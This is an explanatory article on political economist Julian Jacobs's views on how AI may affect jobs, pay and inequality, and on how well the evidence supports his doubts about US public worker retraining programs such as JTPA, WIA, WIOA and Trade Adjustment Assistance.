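# Julian Jacobs on AI, Inequality and Work

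## Who is Julian Jacobs, and what has he written about AI and work?

Julian Jacobs is a political economist who studies how artificial intelligence may affect jobs, pay and inequality. He is a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford and has worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He argues that past waves of technology, from the steam engine to the industrial robot, widened inequality more than they destroyed jobs. He also argues that publicly funded retraining for displaced workers, the usual government remedy, has a poor record in the United States. He makes both arguments most fully in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, an essay on American public retraining programs since the 1930s.

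The point about inequality leans partly on a statistic called the labor share: the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. The labor share can fall while pay rises. If national income grows by 10% and total pay by only 5%, a labor share of 60% slips to about 57%, and capital owners collect most of the new income. Jacobs cites the economist Loukas Karabarbounis for the US figure in 2022, just under 60%, the lowest since the Great Depression. (He writes that the share declined "once inflation was accounted for", which is an odd qualification, since inflation raises the top and the bottom of the fraction alike.)

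Economists classify retraining and job-search help as active labor market policy, meaning public help to get people into work. Passive policy, such as unemployment insurance, gives people an income while they are out of work. Doubts about retraining do not apply to passive policy, or even to all active policy. Jacobs reports that one-on-one career counseling, also an active measure, raised employment and earnings in a federal evaluation.

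Forecasts of who will need such help often start from AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Researchers break a job into tasks, estimate what AI could do in each, and combine the estimates into a score for the occupation. The score does not measure jobs lost. A firm may find the software too expensive or unreliable, or it may keep its staff and get more work out of them. In *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings, Jacobs (2025) calls such measurements "highly speculative" because employers may be unable or unwilling to automate work that a machine could in theory do.

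### Career and affiliations

Jacobs is writing his doctorate in Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, where he specializes in comparative political economy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as an affiliate in its profile *Julian Jacobs*. He earned his undergraduate degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Brown University and a master's at the London School of Economics on a Fulbright scholarship. He has worked in the Office of President Barack Obama, at Brookings and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In 2023 he was senior economist at the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank for central banks and public investors.

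The Center for Data Innovation's author page, *Julian Jacobs*, adds the Center for AI Safety and University College London to the list. It also describes him as a Google Public Policy Fellow with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank. The page for *Harnessing AI for Economic Growth While Ensuring Equality with Julian Jacobs* (2025), from the podcast AI, Government, and the Future, describes him as a "Public Policy Fellow at Google", which is probably the same fellowship.

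Jacobs was at Google DeepMind in late 2025, but whether he still works there is less clear. The firmest dates come from two technical papers that list him among their Google DeepMind authors: Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), *Virtual Agent Economies*, from September, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), *Distributional AGI Safety*, from December. In June 2026, Reletter's directory entry for *AI Policy Perspectives*, the newsletter that first ran his retraining essay, still described him as "Researcher at Google DeepMind", though people often leave such profile lines unchanged after they move on. The Oxford initiative's profile, as of August 2026, calls his doctoral candidacy current but lists DeepMind among the places for which he "has worked". That wording fits either a past or a current job, so it is the safe description for the period after late 2025. Brookings gives only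 his Oxford affiliation, but it attaches the same line to a July 2023 report, so the line looks like a standing profile and is little guide to his other employment at any given date.

AI Policy Perspectives is a free Substack newsletter. It comes out about once a week and had published 88 issues by June 2026, on subjects from criminals' use of AI to the football World Cup. According to its self-description on Sidestack, members of Google DeepMind's policy team organize it "in a personal capacity", and outside contributors write for it on the same terms. Jacobs's essay is therefore his own view and not company policy. Nothing in it flatters the industry, but his employer is still relevant because he was writing about job losses from AI while working for an AI developer, and one of his proposals is that AI laboratories help to forecast which jobs will be lost.

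### From inequality to retraining

Before he wrote about retraining, Jacobs wrote about inequality and its political effects. In *Automation and the radicalization of America*, a commentary published by Brookings in November 2021, he combined American election surveys from 1990 to 2016, covering 26,311 people, with the consultancy McKinsey's estimates of how much of each occupation machines could take over. People in jobs with high automation potential scored about 5 percentage points lower on political engagement than people in jobs with low potential, 16 points lower on support for the media, and 25 points lower on an index that sets individualism against obedience. These are raw differences between averages. People with less schooling and lower incomes were more likely to be in high-automation jobs, so the gaps may owe as much to education or poverty as to any threat from machines. The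 commentary also makes an economic argument that he has repeated since, that new technology can raise the returns to capital faster than wages and reduce middle-wage work.

Jacobs applied that argument to AI in OMFIF's *The macroeconomics of artificial intelligence*, from June 2023. He wrote that AI was likely to increase inequality but unlikely to cause mass unemployment. He attributed roughly 33% of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2014 to computerization, and he expected AI to work in the same way, through skill-biased technological change, in which technology raises demand for some skills and lowers it for others. He saw "currently no evidence" that the economics of AI differed in substance from those of earlier technologies, and he called fears of joblessness "misplaced". A few months later, in *AI and the global economy*, his introduction to an issue of OMFIF's bulletin,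 Jacobs (2023) conceded that until that year, research on AI's effects on the wider economy had been effectively speculation, or at best extrapolation from earlier technologies, because AI had hardly shown up in economic data.

Jacobs also wrote about the geography of AI. Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023), in *Building AI cities*, found that six US metropolitan areas accounted for nearly half of the past year's job postings in generative AI. Muro and Jacobs (2024), in *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, argued that concentrating research and design work in a few coastal cities harms both AI development and American economic growth.

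Jacobs's geographic work is relevant here mainly because it led to a talk in which he recommended worker training, a policy he had come to doubt by 2025. *Spatial Inequality in AI Industry Growth* (Jacobs, 2023), the slide deck dated 15 September 2023 that Poland's central bank has put online, concludes that there is a "need for redistribution and worker training programs", as well as regional investment. In the Brookings commentary of 16 May 2025, Jacobs said policy memos and consulting reports should avoid clichés about the need to "reskill" workers and base their advice on evidence about which policies work. The earlier recommendation was only one line on a closing slide, and he does not discuss the change in the later pieces. His view of inequality stayed much the same.

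*AI & the Retraining Challenge* is harder to date. The Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with how societies share the gains from AI, has republished the full text without a date and credits AI Policy Perspectives as the original publisher. The best clue is a passage on the Trump administration's plan to merge federal training programs into one funding stream named "Make America Skilled Again". The administration proposed this in its spring 2025 budget request, and Jacobs writes that Congress is still deliberating on it. The essay therefore cannot be much older than the Brookings commentary, and it was most likely published later in 2025.

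The two technical papers of 2025 deal with economies in which AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues ask how to design these markets so that a crash in them does not spread to the human economy. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general AI may first emerge from many cooperating agents, so safety work should also govern how agents interact. Work and pay come up mainly in *Virtual Agent Economies*, which warns that agents could replace labor on a large scale and cites Jacobs for the view that training is "not a panacea" and needs a stronger safety net beside it.

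### The essay and the Brookings commentary

The Brookings commentary and the newsletter essay cover the same federal programs and the same main evaluations. Each offers four recommendations, and their last sentences share a phrase about preserving "worker livelihoods, opportunity, and dignity". They differ in how firmly Jacobs judges the evidence and how far he trusts history as a guide to AI.

Jacobs describes the evidence on retraining more softly in the commentary than in the essay. A heading in the commentary describes the findings as "mixed", and he attributes much of this to method: people who choose to retrain differ from people who do not, and statistical matching cannot fully correct for that. He raises the same difficulty in the essay but finds "little evidence" that retraining programs "have been effective". Both pieces report a national evaluation of the Workforce Investment Act,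 the main federal training law from 1998 to 2014, in which the training services brought no gain in earnings or employment. In the commentary he adds that the evidence "remains inconclusive", but he gives no such caveat at that point in the essay.

The commentary and the essay differ less in practice than their wording suggests, and neither is simply the more pessimistic. Even in the commentary, Jacobs says outright that policymakers should be skeptical of retraining as a response to AI. But he is more positive there about sectoral training, which providers design with employers for jobs in a particular industry. He calls its record "overwhelmingly positive," although he doubts that the results will generalize and suspects that such programs may change who gets the good jobs without adding to their number. In the essay, he describes the same research as "nascent positive evidence" from small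 trials.

The essay and the commentary differ more in how they treat AI itself. In the essay, Jacobs starts with the historical pattern that total employment eventually grew while inequality widened. He asks whether AI will have similar effects and answers "We don't know." He expects the nearest risk to fall on people who do almost all their work on a computer, in jobs where some human error is already common and not catastrophic, such as remote customer service or entry-level consultancy. He mentions more dramatic outcomes only near the end, as a possibility. In the commentary, he gives that possibility much more attention. He writes that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but this "may not be the trajectory that AI follows", because machines that automate core human thinking could replace workers extremely fast. Both pieces differ from his view in June 2023, when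 he was confident that AI was an extension of existing trends in digital technology.

How much retraining can help depends on which picture is right. If AI follows the old pattern, most people will have work, and the question is whether retraining can get them into better-paid work than they would have found anyway. If AI breaks the pattern, there may be too few decent jobs to train anyone for, and even an excellent program would disappoint. The poor results of past American programs are much more relevant to the first case than to the second, where the problem would be a shortage of jobs rather than the quality of the teaching. Jacobs uses both lines of argument. In the commentary, he lists a possible shortage of jobs separately from the programs' weak record, which gives even someone who discounts that record a reason to look beyond retraining.

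In the commentary, Jacobs also goes further than in the essay by questioning whether employment should remain a condition for government benefits. In the essay, he asks more generally whether work should be the main measure of what a person contributes. But the essay is the better guide to how he connects inequality with retraining, because it discusses the labor share and gives a much longer history of the programs.

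In the essay, Jacobs said he hoped to write follow-ups on private retraining and on the experience of other countries. Neither appears to have come out, and this is his only known essay on work for AI Policy Perspectives. His case against retraining therefore covers only American public programs. He has not yet tested it against countries that spend far more on active labor market policy, or against employers' own training programs.

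## How does he expect AI to affect jobs, pay and inequality?

Jacobs expects AI to widen inequality in two ways, both drawn from the history of computers and industrial robots. Owners of capital collect a growing share of national income, and new technology makes some workers more valuable while it takes over the work of others. In the retraining essay, Jacobs concedes that economists still dispute how much either process contributed to past inequality. He also describes both as they occurred in the United States, where unions were mostly losing members, so the same technology might increase inequality less in a country with stronger unions.

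### How technology widens the gap

A firm that buys software to do part of its employees' work needs fewer paid hours per unit sold. Its owners keep the savings unless competitors force them to cut prices or staff can bargain for higher pay. In his 2023 article for OMFIF, Jacobs gave reasons to doubt that either would happen. He thought computerization had already weakened workers' bargaining power, and he expected AI to concentrate markets because talent and computing are expensive. In the essay he adds that past gains went especially to people with large stakes in fast-growing companies.

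Workers can gain even as inequality grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that output rises from 100 to 110 while the labor share falls from 60% to 57%. Total pay rises 4.5%, from 60 to 62.7, and capital income rises 18%, from 40 to 47.3. If the number of workers stays the same, people who live on wages alone gain 4.5% on average, while those who get half their income from shares and property gain about 11%. Inequality grows because the rich own much more capital than others, so a falling labor share favors them.

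Jacobs cites Karabarbounis's figure of just under 60% for the US labor share. This is consistent with Jacobs's account but can't prove it, because trade, weaker unions or less competition between firms could also have lowered the labor share.

Skill-biased technological change works through the demand for different kinds of labor. Computers and robots took over much of the work of clerks, bookkeepers and assembly-line workers, who earned middling wages. The same machines created well-paid jobs for software engineers, roboticists and data analysts. These high earners then spent more on shopping, health care, restaurants and personal grooming, which added low-wage jobs. Many displaced workers could not get into the well-paid jobs, so employment grew at the top and bottom and shrank in the middle. (Many economists call this hollowing-out "routine-biased" change and keep "skill-biased" for technology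 that favors the better educated across the board. Jacobs uses the one term for both.)

His estimate that computerization caused roughly 33% of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2014 is harder to trace. In the OMFIF article, he credits the economists David Autor, Claudia Goldin and Daron Acemoglu with working out the mechanism, but he does not cite a study for the number or say which measure of wage inequality it refers to. If the estimate is right, other causes account for about two-thirds of the growth.

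### A less confident view of jobs

Jacobs called fears of joblessness "misplaced" in 2023, reasoning that when machines make goods cheaper, households spend the money they save on new things that other people are paid to make. He did not think the process was painless, and pointed out that living standards fell considerably for many working- and middle-class Britons during the industrial revolution, even though work did not run out.

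In the May 2025 Brookings commentary, Jacobs still finds no evidence that technology has ever raised unemployment for long, but he now worries that machines might take over core human thinking. Such machines might do much of the new work as well as the old, so spending on new things would create fewer jobs for people. Even if good new jobs appeared eventually, workers might lose their old ones too quickly to train for them. Jacobs is less confident than he was in 2023, but he presents this as a scenario, with no probability or date, rather than as a forecast of mass unemployment.

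Jacobs thinks the first workers at risk are those in computer-based jobs where some error is tolerable. AI models can work directly with what is on a screen, and employers who accept human mistakes may also accept a machine's. His examples include customer service staff, would-be consultants, and graduates hoping to join law firms or content agencies. Warehouse workers could follow if robots become cheap and capable enough.

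This list does not fit neatly with his account of computerization. Bookkeepers and assembly-line workers earned mid-range wages, whereas trainee lawyers and consultants usually go on to earn high ones. If AI takes the trainee jobs, it will not simply repeat the earlier loss of mid-wage work, and Jacobs does not discuss the difference.

### What employment records show

Jacobs complained in the essay that no study of AI and jobs yet had both breadth and depth. The closest since then is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), a Stanford study revised in August 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They split occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment by age.

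Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89/110 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs.

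The details match Jacobs's forecast fairly well. He had included people who "would like to work in" computer-based jobs among those at risk, and employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were also largest where people use AI to do a task outright. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This resembles skill-biased technological change, except that the effects differ by workers' experience instead of by a job's place in the wage scale. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has hardly changed so far.

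It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* groups the Stanford study with others that correlate exposure scores with employment trends, and anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time would produce the same correlation. In January, when the Stanford estimate stood at 16%, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the case for AI as the cause was flawed. In the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to several rival explanations by showing that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for remote work. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, a difference that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026)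 trace mainly to the education, health care and public administration sectors in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They call their results descriptive, which seems right. AI is a good candidate for explaining part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

France shows a similar decline in hiring. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined permanent contracts, France's secure form of employment. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on these contracts. Contract terminations also fell, by 23% in the most exposed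 occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Young people who had jobs kept them longer, which left fewer openings for those who did not. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The French results only weakly support the part of Jacobs's forecast about computer work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs better suited to remote work are easier to automate. But the researchers had a language model score each occupation partly on whether it requires someone to be physically present, so remote jobs score high by construction. The link is therefore weak evidence that employers are replacing remote workers first. The article's title, which translates as "Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI", also goes further than the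 study, which found no clear fall in headcount.

Statistics Canada is more skeptical still, and found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). A weak job market for young workers in general could also have caused it, and would explain the 7.5% drop in the French occupations least exposed to AI. AI explains at most the extra decline in exposed jobs, which is large in France and the United States.

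The evidence from the three countries reasonably supports Jacobs's view of who is affected first, but it provides no evidence of a rapid collapse in employment. The studies do not test his other condition, that some error be tolerable, because they do not measure how much error an employer will accept.

### Could AI narrow pay gaps instead?

If AI mainly threatens well-paid work, it could make wages more equal. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that gives the authors' own views, explored this with a model of the British economy. They started from a survey of 28,588 employees. About 60% of workers at the 90th income percentile were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Exposure to earlier automation ran the other way. Nearly half of the lowest earners had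 highly routine jobs, against fewer than a fifth of the highest. (That also differs from Jacobs's account, in which the middle lost most.)

In their model, the wage of each group of workers is w = (1 − α) × (η / l) × Y, where Y is national output, η is the weight of the group's work in that output, l is the amount of labor in the group, and α is the share of the group's tasks that machines perform. Suppose AI raises α from 0.40 to 0.46 for lawyers. Then (1 − α) falls by 10%, from 0.60 to 0.54, so lawyers' wages fall unless output grows by more than 11% or their remaining work becomes more valuable. If α stays the same for cleaners, they gain from any growth in output.

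Capital income moves in the opposite direction. When machines do more of the work, demand for capital rises faster than its supply, and returns go up. High earners own most of the shares and other risky assets, so they collect most of the increase. Rockall and colleagues measure the change in inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything.

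| Scenario in Rockall and colleagues' model | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Past automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |
| AI that only replaces labor | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |
| AI that also makes some workers more productive | −0.22 points | a similar rise |

The wealth results support Jacobs, who had written that earlier technologies widened wealth inequality most of all. They are stronger when firms in the model can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves more money. The wage results go against him, but only slightly when AI in the model also helps the high earners whose tasks it takes over. Nobody knows how far AI will shift income toward capital, so Rockall and colleagues assumed a shift equal to that of 1980–2014, and all their numbers depend on this assumption. Workers in the model also never become unemployed or change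 occupation, so it cannot test the rapid displacement that Jacobs raised in 2025.

Another reason to doubt that wage gaps will narrow is that the model treats everyone in an occupation as equally exposed. In the ADP records, young workers lost ground while experienced workers, who are usually better paid, did not. If AI keeps people out of good careers but spares those already in them, the highest wages will not fall.

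In April 2026 ITIF, a think tank where Jacobs has been a fellow, published a blunter challenge, an opinion piece titled *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*. It makes several arguments but offers no data for them. One is that AI companies will not absorb the economy's profits, because they sell a tool to other firms and must compete for customers. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects three or four laboratories to own everything, but Jacobs's argument doesn't depend on that prediction. If an insurer replaces clerks with software, the gain can go to the insurer's shareholders even when the software is cheap.

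ITIF also argues that plumbers, nurses and kindergarten teachers will keep their jobs, and that lower prices will leave people with money to pay for other work. In 2023, Jacobs said much the same about prices. His later doubt is about how fast and how widely machines could take over.

Jacobs and ITIF disagree more sharply over well-paid jobs. ITIF claims that eliminating half of them would reduce inequality, since there would be fewer high earners and everyone else would pay less for their services. Whether this is right depends on who gets the money saved. For example, if two people earn 200 each and eight earn 50 each, the Gini is 30. AI then takes one of the well-paid jobs, and its holder finds work at 50. If the 150 saved goes to customers as lower prices, the Gini falls, as ITIF predicts, to about 21. If it goes to the remaining high earner, who owns the firm, the Gini rises to about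 34. Which case is closer to reality depends on how strongly firms compete, which neither Jacobs nor ITIF estimates.

Finally, ITIF argues that inequality comes mostly from extreme winners, such as a hedge fund manager earning $500 million, and that AI will not change this. But founders with large stakes in fast-growing companies are also extreme winners, and Jacobs had them in mind. His account is a stronger response to ITIF on wealth than on wages, where he has no figures of his own for AI's effect.

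### Technology and political division

Jacobs also expects AI's unequal effects on workers to divide people politically. He tested this in *The artificial intelligence shock and socio-political polarization* (2024), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, using survey answers from 26,311 Americans. He used occupations' automation potential scores to identify workers whom AI would likely displace, and their AI exposure scores to identify those it would likely help. In a regression that controlled for differences between years and regions, the likely losers were more often culturally conservative and economically left-leaning, while the likely winners were more often socially liberal and fiscally conservative.

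The study found an association between occupations and opinions. It cannot show that AI changed anyone's politics, because both sets of scores date from 2019 or earlier, before chatbots were in wide use. Exposure also now looks like a less reliable way to identify the winners, since the young workers who have fallen behind in the ADP records are in exposed occupations.

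## Does the evidence support his doubts about public retraining?

The evidence supports weaker doubts than Jacobs expresses in his retraining essay. Most evaluations of American public retraining found small or uncertain benefits, and none shows that it can move large numbers of displaced workers into better jobs. But Jacobs misreports the most important randomized trial, in which retraining significantly raised adult women's earnings, and he leaves out research in which retraining worked well.

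### From employment offices to vouchers

Federal help for jobseekers began with job placement. In 1933, when about a quarter of the labor force was out of work, the Wagner-Peyser Act created a national network of employment offices, which offered only rudimentary training. Jacobs dates large-scale retraining to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Over the next decade, 1.9 million people trained under it. Men typically trained as machine shop workers, mechanics and welders, and women for office work. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act replaced the 1962 act in 1973. It paid for entry-level jobs in public agencies and nonprofits, and began to shift decisions to states and cities. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) gave local business representatives a supervisory role and limited help mostly to poor people.

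The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) opened the system to everyone and introduced vouchers, so that people could choose their own courses. Its 2014 successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), let them start training without first going through more general services. The Trump administration's 2025 plan to merge WIOA's programs could also replace much of the training with apprenticeships and cut the budget. The merger had not displaced WIOA by May 2026, when Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, still described it as the source of most federally funded help of this kind. (The paper lists Jacobs at both Oxford and Google DeepMind, so he apparently still had a post at the company that spring.)

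WIOA's training budget is small. About 500,000 people a year take part in its two main streams for adults, one mostly for people on low incomes and one for workers who have lost stable jobs. About 200,000 of them get training vouchers, which cost roughly $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. The government spends 50 times as much, $25 billion a year, on Pell Grants for undergraduates. JTPA services cost about $2,400 per participant in the late 1980s, when a dollar bought more than twice what it buys now. The National Academies' *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* cites an estimate by Rachel Lipson of Harvard's Project on Workforce that the US spends about 0.1% of GDP on all active labor market policy, second to last in the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Even with good teaching, a few months of cheap training would probably have only modest effects, which are hard to detect.

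### Who signs up for training

Jacobs reports that 70% of WIOA participants had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they left the program. To judge whether the program helped, we also need the employment rate of similar people who did not take part. If that rate was 68%, WIOA raised employment by 2 percentage points. If it was 73%, WIOA lowered employment by 3 points, perhaps because participants sat in classrooms while others took jobs.

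The 70% figure is also weak evidence about training in particular. In the essay, Jacobs applies it to people who have finished retraining, but in the Brookings commentary he applies it to participants in WIOA's core programs, which include ordinary job-search help. The commentary is probably right, since Jacobs and Canedy found that only about 5% of all WIOA participants receive training.

Non-random selection, the problem Jacobs raises in both pieces, makes it hard to find out how similar people would have fared without training. People who choose training may be more determined than others, which would make a useless course look effective. Many also enroll just after their earnings drop, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Economists call this drop the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978.

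A randomized trial avoids the problem. Researchers hold a lottery among applicants, offer the program to the winners and turn the others away for a time. Because only chance separates the two groups, a later gap in earnings comes either from the offer or from luck in the draw. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if luck alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

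Without a lottery, researchers often use matching. To judge a course for middle-aged men in rural districts, for example, they compare the later pay of men who took it with that of untrained men of the same age, schooling and work history. They cannot match people on motivation, because no government dataset records it. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde showed that non-randomized methods did not reproduce the results of a randomized experiment (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). Economists have since improved the methods but still disagree about how far to trust them.

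### What the randomized trials found

The JTPA trial was the first to use a lottery to evaluate an ongoing national training program. Between November 1987 and September 1989, researchers randomly split 20,601 applicants in 16 local areas into two groups: two-thirds could enroll, and one-third could not for 18 months. Jacobs writes that the trial found "no statistically significant improvement in employment rates, employment duration, or earnings".

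The original results contradict him. *The National JTPA Study* (1993), from the U.S. Department of Labor, covers the first 18 months. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), uses Social Security earnings records to follow the same people for five years. The table compares lottery winners with the control group. Asterisks mark 18-month results significant at the 5% level, and the last column comes from GAO.

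| Group | Earnings over 18 months | Share who worked at any time in those months | Annual earnings over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 22 and over | +$539 (7.2%)* | +2.1 points* | $300–$600 higher, significant in years 1–4 |
| Men aged 22 and over | +$550 (4.5%) | +2.8 points* | $300–$500 higher, significant in years 1–3 |
| Women aged 16–21, out of school | −$182 (−2.9%) | +2.8 points | No significant difference |
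| Men aged 16–21, out of school | −$854 (−7.9%)* | +1.5 points | No significant difference |

Adult women gained in both earnings and employment, and adult men gained in employment. The men's extra earnings were not significant at 18 months, but they were significant in the Social Security records for three years. The effects per enrollee were larger, because more than a third of the adults who won the lottery never enrolled. Olson (1994), in *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds*, reported 30-month gains per participant of 15% for women ($1,837) and 8% for men ($1,599), which exceeded the cost of training. Of these gains, GAO treats only the women's as significant.

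Jacobs's summary is accurate for young people, who gained nothing. The loss among young men was concentrated in the quarter who had previously been arrested. His summary is also accurate for adults in the fifth year, when the gaps were no longer statistically significant. GAO made that its main finding, so he may have mistaken the fifth-year result for the result of the whole trial. In the Brookings commentary he adds that any gains were "generally short lived", which is closer to the evidence. Even in the fifth year, women who won the lottery earned about $6,600, against $6,200 in the control group. That gap of about 6% might be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit had gone.

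Jacobs makes a smaller error when he calls the sample representative. The researchers did not choose the 16 areas to represent the country, although local programs there performed much like those elsewhere. The small amount of extra training tested is a bigger limitation for his purposes. Among women whom staff recommended for classroom courses, 49% of the lottery winners took occupational training, but so did 29% of the control group, who found it elsewhere. Winning the lottery added only 95 to 110 hours of such training on average. The participants were also poor people with barriers to employment, so the trial is weak evidence of how an experienced accountant or call-center manager would fare.

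The WIA evaluation was more representative. For *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, Mathematica randomly selected 28 local areas and enrolled more than 35,000 people between November 2011 and April 2013. It assigned them by lottery to three groups. The first group could use all WIA services, including training. The second got basic services and one-on-one help from staff, but no WIA-funded training for 15 months. The third got only basic services, such as job listings.

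Over 30 months, people with access to WIA training earned no more than those who had only staff help. Early on they tended to earn less, probably because more of them were in class. Jacobs reports this accurately, but the trial was a weak test of training because many people in both groups trained. In the group with access, 50% enrolled in some kind of training, but so did 41% of the other group, who paid for courses themselves or found other funding. With a difference of only 9 percentage points, even if training raised a person's pay by $500 a quarter, the average gap between the groups would be only about $45, or roughly 1% of their pay. Mathematica calls its evidence on training "inconclusive", though it adds that the results suggest no gain.

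Staff help did better, raising earnings by about 20% over 30 months in surveys and by 7% over 36 months in government employment records. The surveys cover more kinds of jobs, but they depend on people's memories and on who responds, so the lower figure is safer. Few programs in this literature have such strong evidence, and this one added an average of less than half an hour of one-on-one time per person.

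Jacobs describes the study as a "10-year evaluation" of both WIA and WIOA. The project took roughly ten years, but the researchers followed each person for three years at most. They studied the programs as they ran under WIA and considered the results relevant to WIOA because the services remained similar. Jacobs and Canedy nevertheless write that 10-year evaluations suggest "WIOA's retraining streams did not improve outcomes". They also repeat the claim that past randomized trials found no significant gains, so his 2026 work still contains the error about JTPA.

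### Trade, low-wage jobs and the China shock

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is closer to the problem of technological displacement, because it serves people who lost jobs to imports or offshoring. It pays for their training and extends their unemployment insurance while they study. Jacobs relies on *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), which used matching to compare participants with similar people who claimed unemployment insurance but did not join TAA. According to Jacobs, participants were less likely to have jobs in the first two years after their layoffs, and after four years they still worked less and earned slightly less.

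Hyman gives two reasons to discount this result. The workers lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and training could last two or three years, so many trainees looked for work during the Great Recession, while people who skipped training could find jobs before the recession began. The study also stopped after four years, which left little time for training to pay off. Hyman notes that Schochet and colleagues acknowledged the timing problem and that the groups might differ in unmeasured ways.

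Jacobs also cites the economist David Deming and colleagues, who found that about 40% of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs, especially in health care. Nursing assistants, one of the most common examples, earn less than $25,000 a year. This is a fair criticism of what the government pays for, but the figure doesn't compare trainees with similar people who did not train. A former part-time cashier may still be better off as a nursing assistant. The courses are also more varied than that example suggests. In the records Jacobs and Canedy examined, 16% of people leaving training became truck drivers and 5% became registered nurses.

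*The China Shock*, a 2016 paper by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, traces how the surge of Chinese imports from the 1990s affected American regions that manufactured goods such as textiles, furniture and toys. Many displaced workers found no new job or moved into worse ones, for example as cashiers or security guards. Jacobs cites the paper and presents this as a challenge that WIA and WIOA were supposed to meet.

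Research on the China shock shows how badly displaced workers can fare without effective help, but it does not evaluate training. Autor and colleagues compared places and workers by how much import competition they faced, and most of those workers never entered a retraining program. Hyman notes that people hit by Chinese imports turned to disability insurance rather than to TAA. The China shock is therefore better evidence that retraining reached too few people than that it failed those it reached. WIOA also became law only in 2014, after most of the damage was done.

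### Studies in which retraining paid off

Hyman's study of TAA is the strongest evidence against Jacobs. A group of laid-off workers gets TAA benefits only if the Department of Labor agrees that foreign trade cost them their jobs. The department assigns each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approve more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers can have different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their skills or motivation. Hyman used these differences much as a trial uses random assignment, and followed about 300,000 workers through Census Bureau records.

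Workers who received the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who did not retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, they were also 28 percentage points more likely to change industries and 20 points more likely to move to another local labor market. By the tenth year, however, retrained workers and the comparison group had the same annual income. Hyman attributes this to short courses in skills that soon became obsolete. A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, published by the Census Bureau, reports the same main results.

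This pattern partly reconciles Hyman's findings with those of Schochet and colleagues. If trainees lose income at first and gain it back later, a four-year study will show worse results than a ten-year one, especially if a recession begins partway through. Jacobs and Canedy now acknowledge that the effects of TAA "can take years to materialize", which Jacobs did not mention in his essay.

Hyman's design accounts for differences in workers' motivation better than matching does, but it depends on petitions reaching strict and lenient investigators more or less at random. It also tests training and income support together, so Hyman has to infer that training caused the lasting gains, which he does partly because they faded only in states where courses were short. The package is expensive, averaging $10,000 a year for two years of training plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment insurance.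 Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between 0% and 9.1%, which he regards as a lower bound. Retraining can evidently help displaced workers, but his study is little guide to what a $2,500 voucher would achieve.

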